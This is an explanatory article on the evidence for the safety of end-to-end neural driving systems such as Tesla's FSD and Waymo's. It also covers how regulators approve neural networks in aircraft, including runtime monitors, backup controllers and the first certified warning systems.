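Tesla's cars use eight cameras and no radar or laser scanner to see the road. The company's filing describes a neural network that imitates good human driving, and cites a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, for more detail on the design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi, whose networks it also describes as turning raw sensor data directly into steering commands. That short description does not show whether their cars also use intermediate outputs or separate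 checks.

### Good scores without a view of the road

Researchers have often compared end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the distance between that path and the human driver's. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, against a small network called Ego-MLP. Ego-MLP received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left", with no camera images.

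| Planner | Average distance from driver's path | Paths that hit a road user or obstacle | Paths that hit a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
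| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Ego-MLP came closest to the driver's path, partly because the cars drive more or less straight in 73.9% of the data. The car's own motion is a shortcut feature here, as it was in the earlier driving networks with causal confusion.

A path one metre short because the car drives slightly too slowly gets the same distance score as one that is a metre to the side and on the pavement. The last two columns show differences that this score misses. With cameras only, UniAD planned paths that were further from the driver's path than those of a rule that always goes straight on, but UniAD's paths hit the road edge less than a quarter as often.

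Li and colleagues also replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its detection of other vehicles and lanes failed completely, but its planned paths were only slightly worse. When the researchers gave it a speed of 100 metres per second, the paths became extremely impractical. The version of VAD they tested had evidently learned to plan mainly from the car's speed.

### Traffic that reacts

Replaying a recording with a new driver in it is not enough for a closed-loop test because, as Waymo points out, the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. If the recorded driver kept a steady speed but the network brakes for a car cutting in, the recorded car behind continues at its old speed and hits the network's car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The replay can also hide real danger, because it cannot show how other drivers would respond to an aggressive lane change.

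Waymo therefore uses simulated road users that react, for both testing and reinforcement learning. The results depend on how realistic those road users are. Li and colleagues say that simulating realistic road users and realistic sensor data are both open problems.

Published closed-loop results still leave much room for improvement. The best research network that Wang and colleagues compared scored only 65.9, though this does not show how well Tesla's or Waymo's cars drive.

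### Crashes in glare and dust

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has been investigating FSD in poor visibility since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had stopped using radar alongside the cameras in mid-2021. It began work on a better detector of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, this update might have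 affected three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles. That July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras.

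The agency has raised concerns about the warning system but has not concluded that the driving network caused the crashes. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

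NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after first stopping. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction caused a repeatable error. Tesla has since taken action there.

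Other reports describe cars entering the opposite lane, crossing double yellow lines or going straight from a turn-only lane. By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints.

None of these counts is a crash rate. The 14 crashes are only those of a particular kind that NHTSA found, and FSD's 6.5 billion miles cover several countries, so dividing the miles by the crashes, which gives one crash per 460 million miles, does not measure how often FSD crashes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage by driving mode in both investigations. In the visibility investigation, it also believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to missing reports.

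A report that FSD was engaged does not establish the cause of a crash. For the visibility investigation, NHTSA asks about every relevant crash in which FSD was on at any point in the last 15 seconds, so the driver may have taken over before the impact. In June 2026, the agency opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver said an automated driving assistance system was on, but this is not yet a finding. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on partly redacted federal filings, and it is unclear how many of these crashes involved FSD rather than Autopilot, Tesla's more basic assistance system.

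### The driver as part of the control loop

With FSD, a crash usually requires both that the network makes a mistake and that the driver does not correct it in time. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. If a better network makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and misses one in ten, the car crashes at the same rate.

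Even an attentive driver needs time to react and brake. If a car waiting at a red light sets off at 2 metres per second squared and the driver brakes firmly after 1.5 seconds, it stops about 3 metres from where it started. After four seconds without braking, it has travelled 16 metres and is doing 29 km/h. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car covers 45 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and needs another 64 metres to brake hard to a stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it, so an alert "immediately before the crash" is too late.

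NHTSA noted in its July 2026 letter that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA has also asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash in the traffic-law investigation.

Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Those instructions are relevant to who is responsible, but they do not give drivers more time to react.

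Tesla monitors drivers with a camera in the cabin and sensors that detect force on the steering wheel. If the driver ignores warnings for long enough, the car slows to a stop. Tesla reports in its filing that the driver had received an attention warning in the previous seven seconds in 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. Tesla presents this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive, but it amounts to about 13 million lane changes. A camera can also fail to detect inattention when a driver is looking at the road but not thinking about it. One of the exemptions Tesla requests in Europe would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes regardless of the driver's detected state.

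In September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified such a car under the federal safety standards. A month later, the agency began reviewing a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency had not yet decided whether to investigate further.

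A network trained to imitate human drivers could learn to speed from them. Tesla asks European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases it checked, the car drove no faster than the median speed of that traffic. Whether this is related to the alleged speeding in school zones is unknown.

### What Tesla's collision rates compare

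Tesla's filing, unlike the investigations, includes mileage. According to the filing, cars using FSD on North American roads in 2025 had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking. These rates are for the network and its human supervisor together, so they cannot show how the network would perform alone.

Tesla compares collision rates separately for each type of road, which matters because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Suppose every driver, human or machine, had 0.5 collisions per million miles on highways and 2 elsewhere. FSD would then appear about 20% safer overall only because more of its miles were on highways.

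The same problem can occur within one type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was. If owners mainly use FSD on clear days, the weather explains part of the difference. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, and Tesla does not mention this restriction for the manually driven cars in the filing. FSD has a larger advantage, 71–90%, in another comparison, but the other cars in it are mostly early Tesla models without the safety features. Tesla gives that group's 2025 mileage as 120 million in the text, but the figures in its table add up to about 161 million.

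In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove more than 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as about one every 260,000 miles (at 95% confidence), and engineers are probably better supervisors than most customers. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.2% of its tests at intersections. At that rate, about a third of trips with 50 intersections would include at least one failure, although Tesla reports that none of the failures in these tests was safety-critical.

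Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report, says the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium have given provisional approval. It also reports that the cars had trouble with speed limits and road signs in tests in Belgium and Denmark, and that one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen.

### Crash rates without a driver

Driverless taxis give a clearer measure of the automated system because nobody on board corrects it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues, who compared Waymo's crashes over 7.1 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 55% lower for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury. The researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

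Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on what the police record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and sensors explain little of the difference. Waymo itself says its cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in three categories of severity, over more than 170 million miles.

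This is much stronger evidence than Tesla's, but it applies to Waymo's whole system in the cities where Waymo operates. That system also includes laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and the program that checks each path. Waymo gradually moved from many specialised networks to fewer, larger ones, so the miles cover several designs.

Other driverless services may be much less safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's rate was below the benchmark, while the rate for Cruise, a rival service, was well above it. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles without a driver.

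The evidence is weakest for the most severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are far more common than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally safe service would have about a one in seven chance of having none in 200 million miles.

### More data and larger models

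A large fleet encounters rare events more often. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would occur about 190 times in Tesla's roughly 1.9 billion FSD miles in North America in 2025, compared with 20 times in Waymo's 200 million. Tesla says it trains on many situations that most drivers will never encounter.

Waymo also argues that larger networks trained on more data improve predictably, as language models do. A car's computer cannot run the largest networks, so Waymo first trains a large "teacher" network and then a smaller "student" to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo reports that students trained this way improve faster with scale. Neither of its two accounts includes measurements of how the rate of dangerous mistakes falls as the networks grow.

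More training examples help with some failures more than others. A network cannot learn to avoid a car that glare has hidden from its cameras, although it might learn to recognise the glare and slow down. Recordings of careful drivers also rarely show how to recover from the mistakes a network makes, which is why 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for ChauffeurNet.

Waymo now gets most of its driving data from its own cars. A program called the Critic searches this data for poor driving, other software generates better alternatives, and the network trains on them. This method resembles DAgger, with software in place of the human expert, so it depends on the Critic detecting the mistakes.

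Tesla reports that FSD's collision rates on non-highway roads fell from 2024 to 2025. This is consistent with the argument that more data and larger networks improve driving. But Tesla released a major new version at the end of 2024, and its customers began using FSD on a different mix of roads, so the improvement cannot be attributed to data or network size alone.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale, and that even models with trillions of parameters make things up. Waymo has tried both approaches, but it also has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios notes, stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record of driverless miles.

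## Monitors, backup controllers and the approval of neural networks in aircraft

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab met US safety standards, but a regulator has to approve the design of a new aircraft control system, including its software, before an airliner carries passengers with it. To get a neural network approved, engineers can collect evidence about the network itself. They can also have simpler software supervise the network and take control when the network is about to do something dangerous.

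### Why one test can cover a whole network

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, comes from RTCA, which also published the ACAS Xu standard. Under it, engineers write down what the software must do, link every piece of code to one of these requirements, and test each requirement. As Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, they also have to check how the software behaves when equipment fails or sensors deliver bad data. The evidence required depends on how bad a failure could be, from level A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to level D, where its effects would be minor.

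At the stricter levels, engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the aircraft is below 150 metres and the landing gear is up, sound a warning". If the gear is down in every test, the line that sounds the warning never runs, and the measurement shows that the tests missed it.

This measurement is nearly useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input passes through all the units, so a single test can give 100% coverage. A stricter measure could require each ReLU unit to be on in at least one test and off in another. But two tests could in principle meet it, while the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Linking code to requirements doesn't work either, because nobody can say which requirement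 each of that network's 13,305 parameters serves.

### Evidence about the data

EASA, the European regulator, asks developers for "learning assurance", which shifts much of the checking from the code to the data. Developers first define the operating domain, for example daylight, a dry runway and a painted centreline. They then show that their data cover this domain without important gaps, and test the network on separate data. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. Finally, developers must show that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer, which may round numbers differently from the one used for training. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project of EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, treats this last step as fundamental.

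Gaps in the data are easy to miss. Five kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and three paint conditions already make 60 combinations, and a million images may contain none that show worn paint in rain at dusk.

As with the ACAS Xu simulations, a perfect test result does not rule out rare mistakes. Even if the network makes no serious mistake on a million independent test images, it could still make one as often as about every 93 hours at one image per second (at 95% confidence). Images from the same flight are far from independent, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million independent images.

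### Supervising a network that nobody has verified

Runtime assurance avoids the need to prove that the network always gives a good command. *GURU* (2026) traces the usual design, called the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. It works roughly as follows:

1. The network calculates a command from the sensor data.
2. A monitor predicts where this command would take the aircraft by the next check, and whether a backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
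3. If so, the aircraft carries out the network's command.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the backup.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the network, which can output anything. The backup can be very simple because it does not have to complete the mission. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground. Its backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up. NASA's F-15 similarly had a conventional controller that took over from the network when the aircraft exceeded certain limits.

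### How much room the backup needs

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, and its backup always turns away with a bank of 45 degrees. In a level turn, the radius is

r = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second, r is about 1,020 metres. A drone flying straight at the boundary moves that far towards it before it is flying parallel to it.

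If the monitor takes up to one second to detect the danger and the drone needs two more to roll into the turn, the drone covers as much as another 300 metres before turning. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller at least 1,320 metres from the boundary.

| Speed | Bank angle | Turn | Three-second delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 30° | 1,770 m | 300 m | 2,070 m |
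| 100 m/s | 45° | 1,020 m | 300 m | 1,320 m |
| 100 m/s | 60° | 590 m | 300 m | 890 m |
| 200 m/s | 45° | 4,080 m | 600 m | 4,680 m |

The drone needs less room if it approaches at an angle. If its course makes an angle α with the boundary and the delay is t, the distance becomes

d = r × (1 − cos α) + V × t × sin α

At 30 degrees this is only about 290 metres. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary adds about 400 metres to the head-on case, because it carries the drone along for the whole turn.

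### Four ways for the backup to fail

If the real delay is five seconds instead of three, the drone ends up 200 metres past the boundary. A larger margin guards against this but causes needless switches. For example, a monitor that always used the head-on distance would interrupt a drone on a 30-degree course a kilometre too early. The original design also never returned control to the network. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for doing so and retrained the network after it had caused a switch.

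A monitor can fail because of a bad measurement even if its calculations are correct. If the network and the monitor use the same position estimate and it is wrong by 500 metres, both will calculate that the drone has plenty of room. Adding identical copies of the network does not help much, because copies with the same input all fail together. If one network gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, three identical copies will too. If the three failed independently, at least two would be wrong only about 3 times in a million, so a majority vote would be very reliable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensors.

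The backup may also have no safe action left if the monitor switches to it too late. In the middle of a corridor 2,000 metres wide, a drone flying straight at one side has 1,000 metres ahead of it but needs 1,320 to stay inside. The monitor has to act earlier, while the drone is still turning towards the side. In more complicated situations, such as several aircraft flying close together, it can be hard to prove in advance that one fixed backup always works.

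Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proposed checking the backup's plan during the flight instead. Before accepting a command, the system checks a plan that starts with that command and then brings the aircraft to safety. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. The backup can then be a neural network too, since the system never relies on an unchecked plan. They applied this to groups of F-16s and proved that the aircraft would not collide, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. This result requires a safe plan at the start and, like the proofs for ACAS Xu, depends on how well the model predicts the real aircraft's motion.

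### TaxiNet: keeping an aircraft on the centreline

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system shows what makes camera-based control harder to supervise. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway or taxiway ahead. From the image, a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, in metres, and how far its nose points away from the line, in degrees. A conventional controller then steers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives this formula for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

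φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the distance from the line, θ the heading error, and φ the steering angle. An aircraft 5 metres from the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a steering angle of 8.1 degrees back towards the line.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A small error in the network's heading estimate can break this requirement. If the estimate is always 2.5 degrees too high, the aircraft settles where the formula gives zero, with its nose parallel to the line and p at −0.44 × 2.5/0.74, or about 1.5 metres to one side. It stays there because the controller cannot detect the error.

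*SAVER* (2024) tested a version of this system with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees and had 100 metres, or 20 seconds, to correct its position. The analysis found that the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the line with a likelihood of at least 90%. The system therefore failed this closed-loop test, but the noise was artificial, and real problems such as glare affect large parts of an image at once.

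### Proving something about every image

Solvers could check an ACAS Xu network for every combination of input values because it has only five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with more than two million parameters. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and nobody can specify which combinations of these numbers are possible photographs of a runway.

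One way around this is to use a much smaller network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reduces the image to 8 by 16 pixels and uses only 32 ReLU units, partly so that a solver can check the network faster. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaces the camera with another network, which generates a runway image for a given position and heading. The solver then has to search only a few inputs instead of every possible pattern of pixels. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to snow-covered runways if the generator never produces them.

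*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the rest of the system to work out what conditions the network's estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay within its limits. This avoids analysing the pixels, but engineers still need evidence that the estimates meet those conditions on real images.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists centreline markings that cannot be seen among the causes of an aircraft running off the side of a runway. A monitor could check for images without visible markings before the network's estimate reaches the controller. ALVINN did something similar by having the network redraw its input image, and Tesla's detector for poor visibility has the same purpose.

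The threshold for raising an alarm is hard to set. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of familiar images and the camera takes one image per second, the monitor will needlessly stop the aircraft about every 100 seconds. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about one in a million if the images were independent, but consecutive images look alike, so false alarms tend to come in groups. The rule also delays the alarm in a real emergency by two seconds, during which the aircraft travels 10 metres.

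*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a range of possible positions instead of an alarm. Engineers measure the network's errors on images where they know the true position. If 95% of the errors are below 0.8 metres, the system treats an estimate of 1 metre as anything from 0.2 to 1.8 metres and allows only actions that are safe throughout this range. The true position is still outside the range for 5% of images, or about three times a minute at one image per second. The 95% also applies only if new images resemble those used to measure the errors, so the method does not replace a monitor for unfamiliar images.

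A taxiing aircraft at least has a simple backup, because it can brake. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after about 11 metres. If it is pointing 10 degrees away from the line, it moves only about 2 metres sideways while stopping. But stopping is not always safe, for example on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

### Frozen networks first

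The FAA, the US regulator, distinguishes "learned" systems, whose networks no longer change, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's first approvals will be for learned systems. EASA initially accepts only networks trained in advance from examples with known answers. It also excludes the two strictest levels, A and B, so a network whose failure could directly cause a crash is not yet eligible.

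A frozen network is the same in flight as when engineers tested it, unlike the network on NASA's F-15, which adapted as the aircraft flew. *Neural-Fly* would be a borderline case, because only its short list of coefficients changes in flight.

Placing a network under a monitor doesn't automatically make it easier to approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's rules, a network must meet the full requirements for its own level even when it is part of a larger system. Runtime assurance can therefore make an aircraft safer without much reducing the paperwork for approval.

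### The rules in late 2026

EASA has mostly written general guidance first. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) made its early guidance binding for certain projects because the existing rules for small aircraft did not adequately cover questions such as how to explain a network's output. The current guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). A proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, in which a person may supervise from a distance or be absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until August 12.

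EASA also proposed its first formal rules for AI on November 10, 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). They set general requirements for Levels 1 and 2 in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its replies in September. A second proposal is to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

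The FAA works case by case. In its 2024 roadmap, it recommends starting with tasks where mistakes matter little and using the existing rules wherever possible. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a level D system from Collins Aerospace in which a small network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the system meets the rules. This was an important step, but the FAA was not approving a finished product.

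Both regulators expect to rely on a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Developers who want to put a policy like the racing drones' into a certified aircraft therefore have no agreed standard to follow.

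### The first approved networks give warnings

In December 2025, the Brazilian regulator ANAC announced a special condition for neural networks in Embraer's runway overrun warning system. The system uses small feedforward networks, frozen before flight, because they calculate quickly and need little memory. That was also the argument for compressing the ACAS Xu tables. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that during a landing the system keeps checking whether the remaining runway is long enough, based on factors such as speed, weight, braking capacity and runway condition. If it isn't, the system warns the pilots, who decide whether to abort the landing or brake harder.

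EASA approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. The European version probably uses the same networks, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms" and does not confirm this. Either way, the system does not operate the aircraft's controls.

Developers also expected PilotEye, which uses cameras to look for other aircraft, to be among the first products. AIN (2024) reported that Daedalean, one of PilotEye's developers, was aiming for certification by early 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. An EASA manager quoted in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later suggested early 2026 for an AI traffic detection system. According to AIN (2025), Daedalean wants PilotEye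 approved at level C, one level stricter than Collins's altitude advice.

### How many hours would be enough?

Companies have a good argument that regulators should approve systems like PilotEye. Gliders, birds and parachutes may carry no transponder, so existing traffic systems can miss them, and rules for recognising them in an image are hard to write. If the network misses a glider, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it, as long as pilots keep looking out of the window. Approving such systems first would also give regulators experience before they consider one that steers the aircraft.

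Critics worry more about rare events than about average accuracy. Military Aerospace lists unusual weather, uncommon equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as conditions that can change how a network behaves. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

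The strength of this objection depends on what the network is used for. For airliners, regulators generally want a failure with major but not catastrophic effects to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or one year of flying by 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For a catastrophic failure, the target is less than one in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing, or 100 years with 10,000 such aircraft.

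Ordinary software doesn't reach the second figure through testing either. Regulators accept it because engineers can read the code and trace it to requirements, and because decades of experience support this process. Developers of a network that controls an aircraft would need an equally convincing substitute for this process. Hours flown with an altitude adviser or a runway warning help regulators judge whether learning assurance works, but they don't count as testing of a different network that steers.
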